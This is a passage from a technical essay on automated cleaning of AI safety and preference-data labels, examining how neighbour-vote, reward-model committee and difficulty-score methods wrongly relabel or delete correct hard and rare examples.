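A label's chance of survival is 15% if its local share is 30%, and 37% if its share is 40%. Consulting more neighbours lowers the chance for a label with a 20% share. With 20 neighbours, and relabelling when at least eleven disagree, it survives about 3 times in 1,000. The method finds errors because a wrong label with a 20% share is just as unlikely to survive, but the vote contains no information that could separate wrong labels from correct ones with the same share.

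Whether a label is kept depends on how common it is among nearby examples, not in the whole dataset. Examples in a language that makes up a thousandth of the data may form their own cluster, where neighbours share the same labels. With *k* at 10, a group needs at least six members close together for any of them to have five neighbours with the same label. The harmless-sounding pesticide question whose answer turns into instructions for making poison is more likely to be wrongly relabelled. Since most of the text is ordinary advice about pesticides, its embedding probably lies among those of ordinary pesticide questions. If all ten neighbours are correctly labelled "safe", the program will flip the correct label "unsafe".

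Some safety data is designed to contain similar examples with different labels. If a guard model ignores the answer, as Lenin and colleagues' did, the natural remedy is to pair a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. But two texts with the same long prompt and different short answers are likely to have similar embeddings, so each would count as evidence against the other's label.

The assumption also affects how many labels the program flags. For example, a dataset might have no labelling errors, with half its texts in regions where 80% are harmful and the other half in regions where 80% are harmless. Neighbours' labels would then agree exactly as often as if every region were uniform and 20% of the labels were wrong. The program would estimate an error rate of 20% and flag a fifth of these correct labels, mostly those that are less common in their region.

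### Protecting a small class

People who work with unbalanced data have known about this problem for decades. The 2025 survey *Data Balancing Strategies* explains that users typically apply Wilson's rule only to the larger class, to avoid deleting members of the smaller class that have neighbours from the larger one.

*Improving Identification of Difficult Small Classes by Balancing Class Distribution* (Laurikkala, 2001) builds this protection into the "neighbourhood cleaning rule". The rule keeps every example of a chosen small class and applies Wilson's rule to the rest. It also deletes examples from other classes if they cause a member of the small class to lose the vote. Laurikkala tested it on ten datasets, most of them medical. The share of small-class cases that a simple classifier recognised rose from 39% to 62%, while its overall accuracy fell from 76% to 71%. However, randomly deleting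 examples from the larger classes raised the share of small-class cases recognised to 63%, so the gain probably came more from balancing the classes than from removing errors.

This kind of protection applies to a whole class, so it can't single out a rare kind of unsafe answer that has the same label as the common kinds. A developer could protect every "unsafe" label, but that would also keep mistakes such as the "unsafe" label on the refusal to help hack Amazon. It would not protect correct "safe" labels on hard examples, such as the nurse's question about overdoses.

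### What Docta changed in the safety datasets

Seven of Zhu and colleagues' 11 datasets contained the same two million or so online comments, with each dataset labelling them for a different kind of harm. The other four contained conversations with AI models. Docta changed 6.16% of labels on average, but the share varied widely between datasets. In the comment datasets, it ranged from 2.22% for obscenity to 5.74% for attacks on someone's identity. In the conversation datasets, it was 4.46% for SafeRLHF, 6.96% for BeaverTails, 12.36% for Anthropic's Red-Team data and 15.11% for Anthropic's Harmless data.

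The last figure is partly a result of how the researchers split preference pairs into single conversations. Most pairs differed only in the final reply, so most conversations had a near-copy with the opposite label. Neighbours would therefore disagree very often, even if the raters had chosen carefully.

When human annotators upheld 415 of 1,000 proposed changes to toxicity labels, the results depended heavily on the direction of the change.

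| Proposed change | Number | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic to toxic | 903 | 342 | 38% |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 97 | 73 | 75% |

Nine in ten changes were to "toxic", although only 14% of the comments had that label to begin with, so a neighbour vote does not always remove the rarer label. Docta ranks the texts with each label separately, and it flagged roughly similar shares of the two groups, about 5% of the non-toxic labels and 3% of the toxic ones. Since most comments were labelled "non-toxic", most of the changes were in that group.

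Of the 585 false corrections, 561 relabelled a harmless comment as toxic. Docta flags a harmless comment when unusually many of its neighbours are labelled toxic. These comments probably include some that quote an insult in order to object to it, and training a model to screen comments requires correct labels for such cases.

Zhu and colleagues report that Docta detected 68.71% of the errors that the annotators found. The annotators found 604 errors, 415 among 1,000 flagged comments and 189 among 1,000 unflagged ones. Docta's recall, the share of all the errors in the dataset that it catches, is much lower, because flagged comments made up half of this sample but only 4.82% of the dataset. In 100,000 typical comments, Docta would flag 4,820, of which about 2,000 would be errors, and would miss about 18,000 errors among the other 95,180. By this arithmetic, which is based on the paper's figures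 but isn't in the paper, recall is about 10%.

Flipping every flagged label would add more errors than it removed, so the flags are more useful as a guide for human reviewers. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Docta saves about 90% of the effort of finding toxic comments labelled non-toxic, but they assume that such comments make up only 3% of the data. The annotators' results imply that about 20% of all labels are wrong in either direction. A flagged label is about twice as likely to be wrong as one picked at random, so the saving for errors in general is closer to 50%.

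The raw labels already gave weight to minority views, since a comment was labelled toxic if at least 30% of its raters found it toxic, and severely toxic if at least 10% rated it severely toxic. Docta uses only the final label, so it treats a comment that barely reached 30% the same as one that every rater found toxic.

One of the comments it changed from toxic to non-toxic suggests that doctors order tests because they are paid to perform them. The old label was right under the dataset's own rule, because at least three in ten raters had found the comment toxic. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless list the change as a corrected error, and most readers would probably agree with the new label. The annotators gave each comment a single verdict and may not have followed the 30% rule either, so some of the 604 errors could be labels that were correct under that rule.

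### Models trained on the cleaned labels

The best evidence for Docta comes from two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, which Zhu and colleagues trained on the raw and the cleaned labels. Cleaning raised F1 scores most for rare kinds of harm, as these results for BERT show.

| Kind of harm | Raw labels, matching test | Cleaned labels, matching test | Raw labels, consensus test | Cleaned labels, consensus test |
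|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 7.9 | 46.5 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Threats | 34.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| Toxicity | 69.8 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Obscenity | 53.2 | 50.9 | 54.4 | 55.5 |

The matching tests scored each model against the kind of labels it was trained on, raw or cleaned. Changing labels to match their neighbours makes them easier to predict, so scores could rise even if the new labels were no more accurate. The consensus test is fairer because it scores both models on the same comments. The gains there are smaller but still large for the rare kinds of harm. A model that scores 8 on severe toxicity has learned almost nothing about it, so cleaning clearly made a difference.

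However, the consensus test contains only comments on which the raw and cleaned labels agree, so it excludes every label Docta changed, including every false correction. If cleaning had taught the model to misjudge hard or unusual comments, much of the damage would probably not show up on this test. On three of the four conversation datasets, most of the improvement disappears on the consensus test. For example, BERT's accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 3.7 points on the matching test but by only 0.4 on the consensus test. On Anthropic's Harmless data, most of the gain remained, at about 15 points on the consensus test compared with 19 on the matching test.

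The test on comments that people rechecked does include disputed cases, and cleaning raised the F1 score there too. But F1 can rise even when fewer labels are correct. If the annotators were right about the 1,000 flagged comments, the raw labels are correct for 585 and the cleaned labels for 415. Yet the raw labels identify only 24 of the 366 toxic comments, while the cleaned labels identify 342. F1 doesn't count correctly labelled harmless comments, so it is 0.10 for the raw labels and 0.54 for the cleaned ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful each type of error is.

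Zhu and colleagues themselves caution that using the tool to amend accurate labels could add errors and make models more biased.

### Newer tests on topics and images

More recent tests of the method use news topics, questions and images instead of safety labels, with the advantage that the true labels are known. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared Docta with its own method in 18 settings. Docta reduced the share of wrong labels in 15 settings and increased it in three. In the best case the share fell from 44% to 33%, and in the worst it rose from 40% to 48%.

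Nguyen and colleagues argue that neighbour methods work poorly near the boundaries between classes, where similar examples can rightly have different labels. In one of their examples, a correctly labelled satellite photograph of a meadow looked rather like a forest. Docta changed the label to "forest", as did the two other existing methods they tested.

Results also depend on the settings. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes SimiFeat as sensitive to the choice of embedding and distance measure. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) introduces a related method whose accuracy varies with *k*, the dataset and the model. A developer without trusted labels has little basis for choosing these settings.

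All three of Docta's failures in the 2026 comparison were on text datasets, including both of those labelled by a language model. Nguyen and colleagues blame heavy corruption for the worst case, but the amount of noise cannot be the whole explanation. Docta also failed on the other dataset labelled by the language model, where only 19% of the labels were wrong to begin with, yet it improved a text dataset in which 78% were wrong. A more likely cause is that a language model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar texts. The wrong labels then lie close together and agree with one another, a situation that Bahri and colleagues' guarantee excludes. The same could easily happen with safety data, since language models now supply many of the labels.

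## Relabelling by the vote of several models

Other models can check a label by judging the example itself, which can expose mistakes that comparing neighbours won't, such as when a language model has labelled a whole cluster of similar texts wrongly. For a preference pair, each model scores both answers and votes against the label if it gives the rejected answer the higher score.

Relabelling with a single model costs the least, but language models don't judge consistently. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models compare four answers to the same prompt, two at a time. In 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the model, the choices went in a circle, for example with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They attribute these circles mainly to random errors, which a developer can average out by running the same model several times. A consistent bias, such as a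 preference for longer answers, recurs on every run, so it can only be outvoted by other models that don't share it.

Under a majority rule, the program flags a label if more than half of the models vote against it, and under a unanimous rule only if all do. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, applied a committee of eight reward models to the Helpful and Harmless data. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The preferred answer suggests talking to the dog to find out what it needs, and the rejected answer recommends a dog bed and toys. All eight models voted against the label, and most people would agree with them.

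### What each voting rule loses

Brodley and Friedl developed the method in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999) while mapping the world's vegetation from satellite measurements. They had good reason to doubt their labels because three existing maps agreed on only about 20% of the land surface.

Their program splits the training data into four parts. It trains three different kinds of classifier on three of the parts and has them classify the examples in the fourth. It repeats this for each part, so every example gets three votes from classifiers that never trained on it. It deletes the examples that the majority, or all three, got wrong, and trains a final classifier on the rest.

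Brodley and Friedl tested this on five datasets, adding labelling errors between classes that experts said people confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. With 14% of the vegetation labels wrong, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the raw data was 76.5% accurate. Unanimous filtering raised this to 82.8% and majority filtering to 85.0%. When the researchers added no errors, filtering made almost no difference.

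"Identifying Mislabeled Training Data" (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) found that unanimous filters throw away less good data than majority filters but keep more bad data. It recommended unanimous filters where data is scarce and majority filters where it is plentiful. Preference datasets are large, so this advice favours majority voting, but a large dataset can still have very few examples of a rare kind.

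Brodley and Friedl warned that correctly labelled exceptions look like errors. They hoped that, among several kinds of classifier, at least one would get an exception right, so that a filter that removes only examples every classifier gets wrong would keep it. Overall accuracy can't show whether this happened for small classes such as broadleaf deciduous forest, which had 15 of the 3,398 vegetation locations.

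*An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks* (2013) found that committees of models used as the final classifier did significantly better when trained on unfiltered data than on filtered data. On one dataset about pastures, accuracy was 86.1% without filtering and 81.1% with the best filter setting, though many of the other differences were under one percentage point. A likely reason is that a committee can outvote members that err because of wrong labels, so it gains little from filtering but loses the good examples the filter removes.

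### Why voting widens the gap between easy and hard cases

Suppose that five models vote, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

When five models vote independently, the majority is right 99% of the time if each model is right 90% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy on easy cases and reduces it on hard ones, widening the gap from 50 percentage points to 67. The same arithmetic applies when human raters vote, or when a model trains on the majority of its own answers.

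A judge can do worse than a coin toss on hard examples because they are often misleading as well as unclear, as when a harmful request is disguised as a lesson plan. People have the same trouble. Brodley and Friedl mention that American Express in Britain found its loan officers were right less than half the time about whether borderline applicants would default.

The following table shows the chance that each rule flags a label with two possible values. Each model is right 90% of the time on "easy" examples and 40% of the time on "hard" ones.

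| Rule | Correct label, easy | Correct label, hard | Wrong label, easy | Wrong label, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 68% | 99% | 32% |
| All five | 0.001% | 8% | 59% | 1% |

On hard examples, all three rules flag correct labels more often than wrong ones. The unanimous rule flags far fewer labels, but its flags are the most misleading, because the five models are about eight times as likely to unanimously reject a label when it is correct as when it is wrong.

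Suppose a dataset has 9,000 easy examples and 1,000 hard ones, and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. The majority rule flags about 2,460 labels, and three quarters of those flags are right. Of the 608 false corrections, 546 are on the 1,000 hard examples.

If the developer flips every flagged label, the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to under 8% across the whole dataset but rises from 20% to 68% among the hard examples. Flipping every label that the majority rejects replaces the original labels with the committee's, so the error rate on hard examples becomes the committee's error rate on them.

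Deletion does less damage, but it still reduces the number of correctly labelled hard examples from 800 to about 250. Deleting examples only when the vote is unanimous removes just 62 of the 800, but it leaves about 935 wrong labels in the dataset instead of about 150.

### Models that make the same mistakes

These figures assume independent errors, but language models' errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

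A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors into a number of effective votes for a committee of *k* judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Their shared mistakes also leaned towards the label "contradiction". It accounted for about half of the confusions on the items that all nine got wrong, but was the right label for only 16.5% of items.

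Correlation weakens the protection that a unanimous rule gives to hard examples, because that protection depends on at least one model getting the example right. With five independent models, the rule flags 8% of correct labels on hard examples. If the models always make the same mistakes, it flags 60%, just as a single model would. The nine judges would have voted unanimously against 51 correct labels in 1,000. (Correlation does have one benefit, since models that are right together catch more wrong labels under a unanimous rule.)

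Choosing the best models for the vote doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Some of the agreement between accurate models may arise because they tend to choose the wrong answer closest to the truth, but a committee of leading models will still have fewer independent votes than it has members.

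*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. If the correct answers had been training labels, the majority would have contradicted about 16% of them, but the 15 models would have unanimously rejected only 1.6%. Changing a label only when every model rejects it can therefore protect most hard examples if the committee is large enough, even when the models' errors are strongly correlated.

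Many preference pairs have no correct answer. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, found that reward models agree with one another on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs in widely used datasets, where one answer is often clearly better. They then built a dataset of 10,000 pairs in which both answers were good and differed only slightly, such as one being more detailed and the other more concise. On these pairs, three other judges agreed with a leading reward model only 53%, 58% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

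Yin and Shi trained a model on the roughly 6,000 pairs where two reward models agreed. Its average score on two chat benchmarks was 55.9, compared with 56.4 and 54.7 for two models trained on all 10,000 pairs, each with labels from one of the reward models. Leaving out the disputed pairs thus reduced the training data by about 40% with almost no loss in average score. They stress, however, that agreement here separates shared preferences from individual ones, not right labels from wrong ones. A developer who keeps only the agreed pairs therefore removes the cases in which reasonable tastes differ.

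### What a committee rejects in safety data

The votes of Yeh and colleagues' eight reward models differed sharply between the two halves of the Helpful and Harmless data.

| Models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% |

A unanimous rule would flag similar shares of the helpfulness and harmlessness labels, but a majority rule would flag 21% of the helpfulness labels and 39% of the harmlessness labels.

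The three annotators from the researchers' laboratory reviewed 160 pairs, 40 from each row of the table. Where they sided with all eight models against the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to simple mistakes, 18% to subjective questions or differing standards, and 18% to pairs in which both answers were harmful, wrong or irrelevant. In the middle two rows, the annotators often judged both answers in a harmlessness pair to be bad, an option that neither the reward models nor the original raters had.

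The researchers based a cleaning method on these findings. It flips labels that all eight models reject, deletes harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models support, and keeps everything else, including disputed helpfulness pairs. On 77 of 100 test prompts, GPT-4o rated the answer from a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as the answer from a model trained on the original data.

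The method preserves some honest disagreement by keeping the disputed helpfulness pairs, but it deletes 31% of the harmlessness data and flips the labels on another 8%. The annotators had read only 20 harmlessness pairs from the group it deletes. A sample that small can show that bad pairs are common in the group, but not that the group contains few hard or rare examples worth keeping.

### PrefCleanBench

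Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets of about 9,000 to 169,000 pairs. Two methods use GPT-4o as a single judge. Two train eight models on the dataset itself and flag the pairs with the smallest average score gap in favour of the label. Four flag pairs by a majority or unanimous vote of six public reward models, then either delete the pairs or flip their labels. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping the most complex prompts.

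For each method, Yeh and Li cleaned the dataset and trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the result. They first trained it to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO. A reward model outside the committee scored its answers to test prompts, and GPT-4o compared 200 of them with answers from a model trained on the uncleaned data. The average rewards for the voting methods were as follows. (Scores are comparable only within a row.)

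| Dataset | Uncleaned | Majority, delete | Majority, flip | Unanimous, delete | Unanimous, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 | 6.278 | 6.842 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 | 4.050 | 4.020 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 | 3.273 | 3.201 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 | 5.211 | 5.371 |

Deleting the pairs that the majority rejected gave the highest reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. The gain was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose prompts cover 19 categories of harm. Deletion also raised the reward there for all four other base models that Yeh and Li tried. These results are good evidence that voting can improve a model's average behaviour. Cleaning even the largest dataset took less than six hours on four graphics processors.

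Flipping the same labels roughly halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li attribute the drop to the many flagged pairs with problems that flipping can't fix. They examined 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were also right, so flipping them created new errors.

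They also compared majority voting with the single GPT-4o judge on pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data where the two methods disagreed. They argue that when both answers are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and keeps the pair about half the time. A committee often splits its vote, which they think makes deletion more likely.

Majority deletion requires at least four of the six models to vote against the label. If each model chose at random between two equally bad answers, this would happen in 22 of 64 cases, or 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. The committee would delete more such pairs than a single judge only if its members shared a tendency to vote against the label.

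Deleting such pairs, in which both answers are harmful, could well help in this set-up, whatever the reason for the deletion, because the first training step teaches the model to imitate the preferred answer even if it is only the less harmful of the two. Flipping the label would only give the model the other harmful answer to imitate. Deletion discards a correct judgement about which answer is worse, but a developer could use that judgement to train a reward model without having a chat model imitate either answer.

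Neither of Yeh and Li's explanations accounts for the result of unanimous deletion. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it cut the reward to 3.273, while majority deletion, which removes all the same pairs and others as well, raised it to 8.478. Two other reward models also gave low scores to the model trained after unanimous deletion, so the problem isn't specific to one reward model. But GPT-4o rated that model's answers as good as or better than those of the model trained on uncleaned data in 52.5% of comparisons, which doesn't suggest a collapse in quality.

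An unlucky training run could explain the result, since the benchmark gives one score per setting without a margin of error. That is less likely because three different treatments ended within 0.1 of one another. Until someone repeats the experiment, it would be a mistake to conclude that unanimous voting is dangerous for safety data.

The voters may also have been less diverse than they look. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 reward models on a leading public ranking were built, directly or indirectly, on the same base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their six voters from that ranking, and one of their extra scorers belongs to the same family as one of the voters. Scorers that resemble the voters could favour data the voters approved, though GPT-4o also preferred the results of majority deletion.

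The benchmark has no true labels, so it can't measure any method's false-correction rate, and its average scores could hide losses on rare prompts. The comparison between voting rules also doesn't control for the number of pairs removed, because each rule removes however many pairs the models reject.

When Yeh and Li deleted the 20% of pairs with the smallest score gaps from PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward rose slightly, to 6.482, but deleting 10%, 30% or 40% lowered it. They also acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints if its designers aren't careful.

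### A production pipeline

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used agreement between models to sort 40 million preference pairs, but it began with human annotation. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, using search engines and language models to help check facts and code. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.

The developers trained a reward model and looked for human-verified pairs that it got wrong. They then searched the unchecked data for similar pairs and had a group of language models label them, guided by human-verified examples in the prompt. They repeated this cycle eight times. When the reward model got an example wrong at this stage, the developers had more examples like it labelled, whereas a simple vote would have marked the example for deletion.

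The annotators gave objective and uncontroversial cases priority over contested pairs, and the team discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better. In early experiments, the developers found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant features such as formatting. This is a practical reason to keep labels consistent, even if doing so excludes minority views.

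The much larger second stage involved no human annotation. If the reward model from the first stage gave a label more than a 50% chance of being right, the label went through without further checks. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair. For a separate filter, the developers trained a "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs. To pass this filter, a label had to agree with the gold model and with either the first-stage model or the language models.

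The developers set aside 14 million pairs and trained their main models only on the rest. For one experimental model, they also flipped the labels of pairs they had set aside and added those pairs back. This model averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without the flipped pairs. Flipping had mostly lowered scores in PrefCleanBench, and it most likely helped here because the flags were more accurate. The developers checked samples of kept and flipped labels against human judgement, using different reward models as filters.

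| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| First-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| First-stage and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The two older models individually reached 57% and 61% agreement on flipped labels, so combining them did not help. Human-verified training data mattered far more than a second vote. In another test, the developers removed human guidance from the first stage. After eight rounds, the average score with flipped pairs included was 74.5, compared with 83.0 with guidance and 72.2 for uncleaned data.

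People agreed with 92% of the flips and sided with the original label in the other 8%. If that rate held for all 14 million rejected pairs, flipping them would reverse about 1.1 million labels that people considered right. The developers don't break the 92% down by type of pair, but wrong flips are probably more common on subjective questions. When guided language models relabelled human-verified pairs, they matched the human label on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. People working without tools matched only 76% of the subjective labels, so some of those mismatches must be differences of opinion rather than errors.

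## Telling a hard example from a wrong label

Some cleaners measure how poorly a model predicts each example's label, during or after training, without using neighbouring examples or a committee of models. They treat the examples with the worst predictions as probable errors. This takes little compute and catches many real mistakes, but it can also flag hard examples whose labels are correct.

### Scores for difficulty

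The simplest score is the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If a model gives an example's label the probability *p*, then

loss = −ln p

The loss is 0.11 when a model gives the example's label a probability of 90%, and 1.61 when it gives the label 20%. Developers usually calculate the loss with a model that never trained on the example and so cannot have memorised its label.

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019), allows for a model being surer of some classes than of others. For each class *j* it calculates a threshold:

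t(j) = average probability of class j among the examples labelled j

In its simplest form, the method flags an example if the model gives a class *j* other than its label a probability of at least *t*(*j*). Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "harmless" and 0.6 for "harmful". A conversation labelled "harmful" keeps its label even if the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.8. Like Laurikkala's rule, this protects a whole class but not a rare kind of example within it. The method found labelling problems in well-known collections of photographs, handwritten digits and product reviews, and models trained on the cleaned data improved. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged were a poor match for the errors people recognised.

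For preference pairs, the usual score is the reward gap:

gap = r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)

The cleaner deletes or flips the pairs with the smallest gaps. A gap far below zero means that the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one, while a gap near zero means that it scores the two about equally. Both kinds of pair are at the low end of the ranking, so if the cleaner deletes or flips enough pairs, it will include both kinds.

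Yeh and Li got mixed results from this method. On the Helpful and Harmless data, deleting the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps raised the average reward from 6.001 to 6.333. On UltraFeedback, the reward fell with each increase in the share deleted, from 4.109 with no cleaning to 3.731 with 40% deleted. Flipping the pairs instead of deleting them lowered the reward on three of the four datasets.

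Other methods record how a network's predictions change during training. Area under the margin, which Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2020, averages a margin over the *T* passes that training makes through the data:

AUM = (1/T) × Σ [z(label) − z(best other class)]

Here *z* is the network's raw score for a class. Dataset cartography, from the same year, tracks the average probability the model assigns to an example's label during training and how much that probability varies. Examples whose labels keep a low probability throughout count as "hard to learn".

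### Why the scores coincide

All these scores measure how far a model's prediction is from a label, and the distance is the same whichever of the two is wrong. The loss is 1.61 if a model gives a probability of 20% to the correct label "safe" on the nurse's question about overdoses, and also if it gives 20% to the wrong label "unsafe" on the refusal to help hack Amazon.

Watching the whole of training doesn't remove the problem. A network tends to learn patterns shared by many examples first and exceptions later. A wrong label is an exception because most similar examples have a different label, and a correct label on an unusual case is an exception for the same reason. (Memorising such exceptions can help a model with other rare cases, so deleting them has a cost.)

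How often a high score indicates a wrong label therefore depends on how many errors the dataset contains. If 200 wrong labels and 100 hard but correct ones have high scores, two thirds of the flags are right. If careful labelling had left only 50 wrong labels alongside the same 100 hard ones, two thirds of the flags would fall on correct labels.

### Planted errors in photographs

In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted how many hard examples a cleaner removes by mistake. They corrupted between 5% and 40% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. They gave 90% of the corrupted photographs a random wrong label and replaced the rest with composite images.

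Chen and colleagues' cleaner combined three scores: disagreement with neighbours, distance from the centre of a cluster of similar images, and difficulty during training. It then sorted the photographs into two, three or four risk groups and kept only the safest. They called a correctly labelled photograph hard if it was among the most difficult 20% with its label.

| Photographs corrupted | Hard photographs' share of false corrections |
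|---|---|
| 5% | 53.3% |
| 10% | 73.8% |
| 20% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 0.12% |

The share depends heavily on how "hard" is defined, so the figures don't firmly show that hard examples are in danger only when errors are rare. At 5% corruption, the share is 18.2% if only the most difficult tenth counts as hard and 81.3% if the most difficult three tenths do. At 20% corruption, the widest definition raises it from 12.0% to 65.2%. The definition makes little difference only at 40% corruption, where the share is at most 1.2% under all three definitions.

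Much of the fall probably comes from the definition of "hard". Corrupted photographs are difficult too, and they appear to take up places in the most difficult 20%, which holds 10,000 photographs. At 5% corruption, the 2,500 corrupted photographs leave about 7,500 places for correct ones. At 40% there are 20,000 corrupted photographs, twice the number of places, so hardly any correct photograph can count as hard, however many difficult ones the cleaner removes.

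The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how likely a hard photograph was to be removed. At 5% corruption, the three-group cleaner removed about 14,100 correctly labelled photographs. If the published shares refer to that version, about 7,500 of these were hard, so it removed practically every hard, correctly labelled photograph and about 16% of the other correctly labelled ones. At 10% corruption, it removed roughly 85% of the hard ones and 4% of the others. The paper does not give these estimates, but its figures for the narrower definition are also consistent with them.

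Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular, because they defined "hard" with a measure closely related to one of the cleaner's own scores. A separate measure of difficulty might show a smaller difference. Hard photographs that were no further than usual from the centre of their cluster made up at most 14.6% of false corrections at any level of corruption.

### Comparing cleaners at equal budgets

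Chen and colleagues also tried to save the hard photographs by adding a fourth group for them and keeping the two safest groups. At first this seemed to work well. Averaged over the four levels of corruption, false corrections fell from 7,389 to 2,054, and the share of removals that were correct rose from 52% to 73%.

The four-group version was simply removing fewer photographs. When the researchers made it remove as many as the three-group version, it made about 7,560 false corrections, slightly more than before. It had also caught fewer of the planted errors, with the share of composite images caught falling from 96% to 74%.

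A low count of false corrections means little unless the cleaners being compared remove the same number of examples or catch the same share of errors.

Comparing versions under equal conditions can also reverse a result. A version without the difficulty score seemed to make the fewest false corrections at low and moderate corruption. But when it had to catch as many errors as the other versions, it made more than three times as many false corrections at 5% corruption and about 1.3 times as many at 20%. Difficulty during training therefore contains information about errors that the other two scores miss.

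Some differences between cleaners are real. At 40% corruption, catching 98% of the errors meant removing 80% of the correct photographs with the two-group version but only 14% with the four-group version. On ImageNet-100, which has a hundred classes, the differences again shrank when the cleaners were compared at equal budgets, but some remained at both 20% and 40% corruption.

These are photographs with artificial label errors, and a frog randomly labelled "truck" is easier to spot than a rater's mistake about a disguised request. Where real errors cluster on hard cases, as they often do in safety data, wrong labels should be harder to tell from hard examples than they were here.

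### The case for dropping difficult examples

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that the hardest examples, even correctly labelled ones, exceed what a model can learn and lower its performance.

They first checked that difficulty is a stable property. They trained four models ten times each on different parts of UltraFeedback and recorded when each model learned to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one in each of 300 test pairs. The order was much the same every time.

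Recording this for a whole dataset would be expensive, so they used the loss instead. They split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. They did this three times and averaged the results. They based the loss on an implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable training has made an answer:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

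The loss on a pair is −ln σ(*g*), where *g* is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Ranking pairs by this loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the time taken to learn them, with a correlation of about 0.93.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all did better when training left out the most difficult 40% or 50% of pairs. Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 12.5% after ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback and 28.9% after training on the easier half. Llama 3 8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult ones.

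*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that training on the hardest quarter of prompts produced weaker models than training on random sets of the same size from the rest. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained on a tenth of UltraFeedback, chosen for its large reward gaps, and scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher than with the full dataset. They argue that random error in a reward model seldom reverses a large gap. The practice has spread to other tasks. *Learning More from Less* (2026), which trains models to read charts, drops pairs of charts that look too similar.

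Gao, Li and colleagues also argue that most of the difficult pairs are not errors. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, performance still declined. However, flipping helps only if more than half of the labels are wrong, so the test can't rule out that a third of them were wrong.

Their evidence on model size matters more for cleaning. Within one model family, the best share of the data to keep rose from about 64% at 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. A developer who permanently deleted what the smallest model couldn't learn would therefore lose examples that the largest could use, amounting to about a sixth of the dataset. The finding supports choosing different data for each model, but it is a poor reason to delete examples from a dataset that other developers will use.

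### What disappears with the difficult pairs

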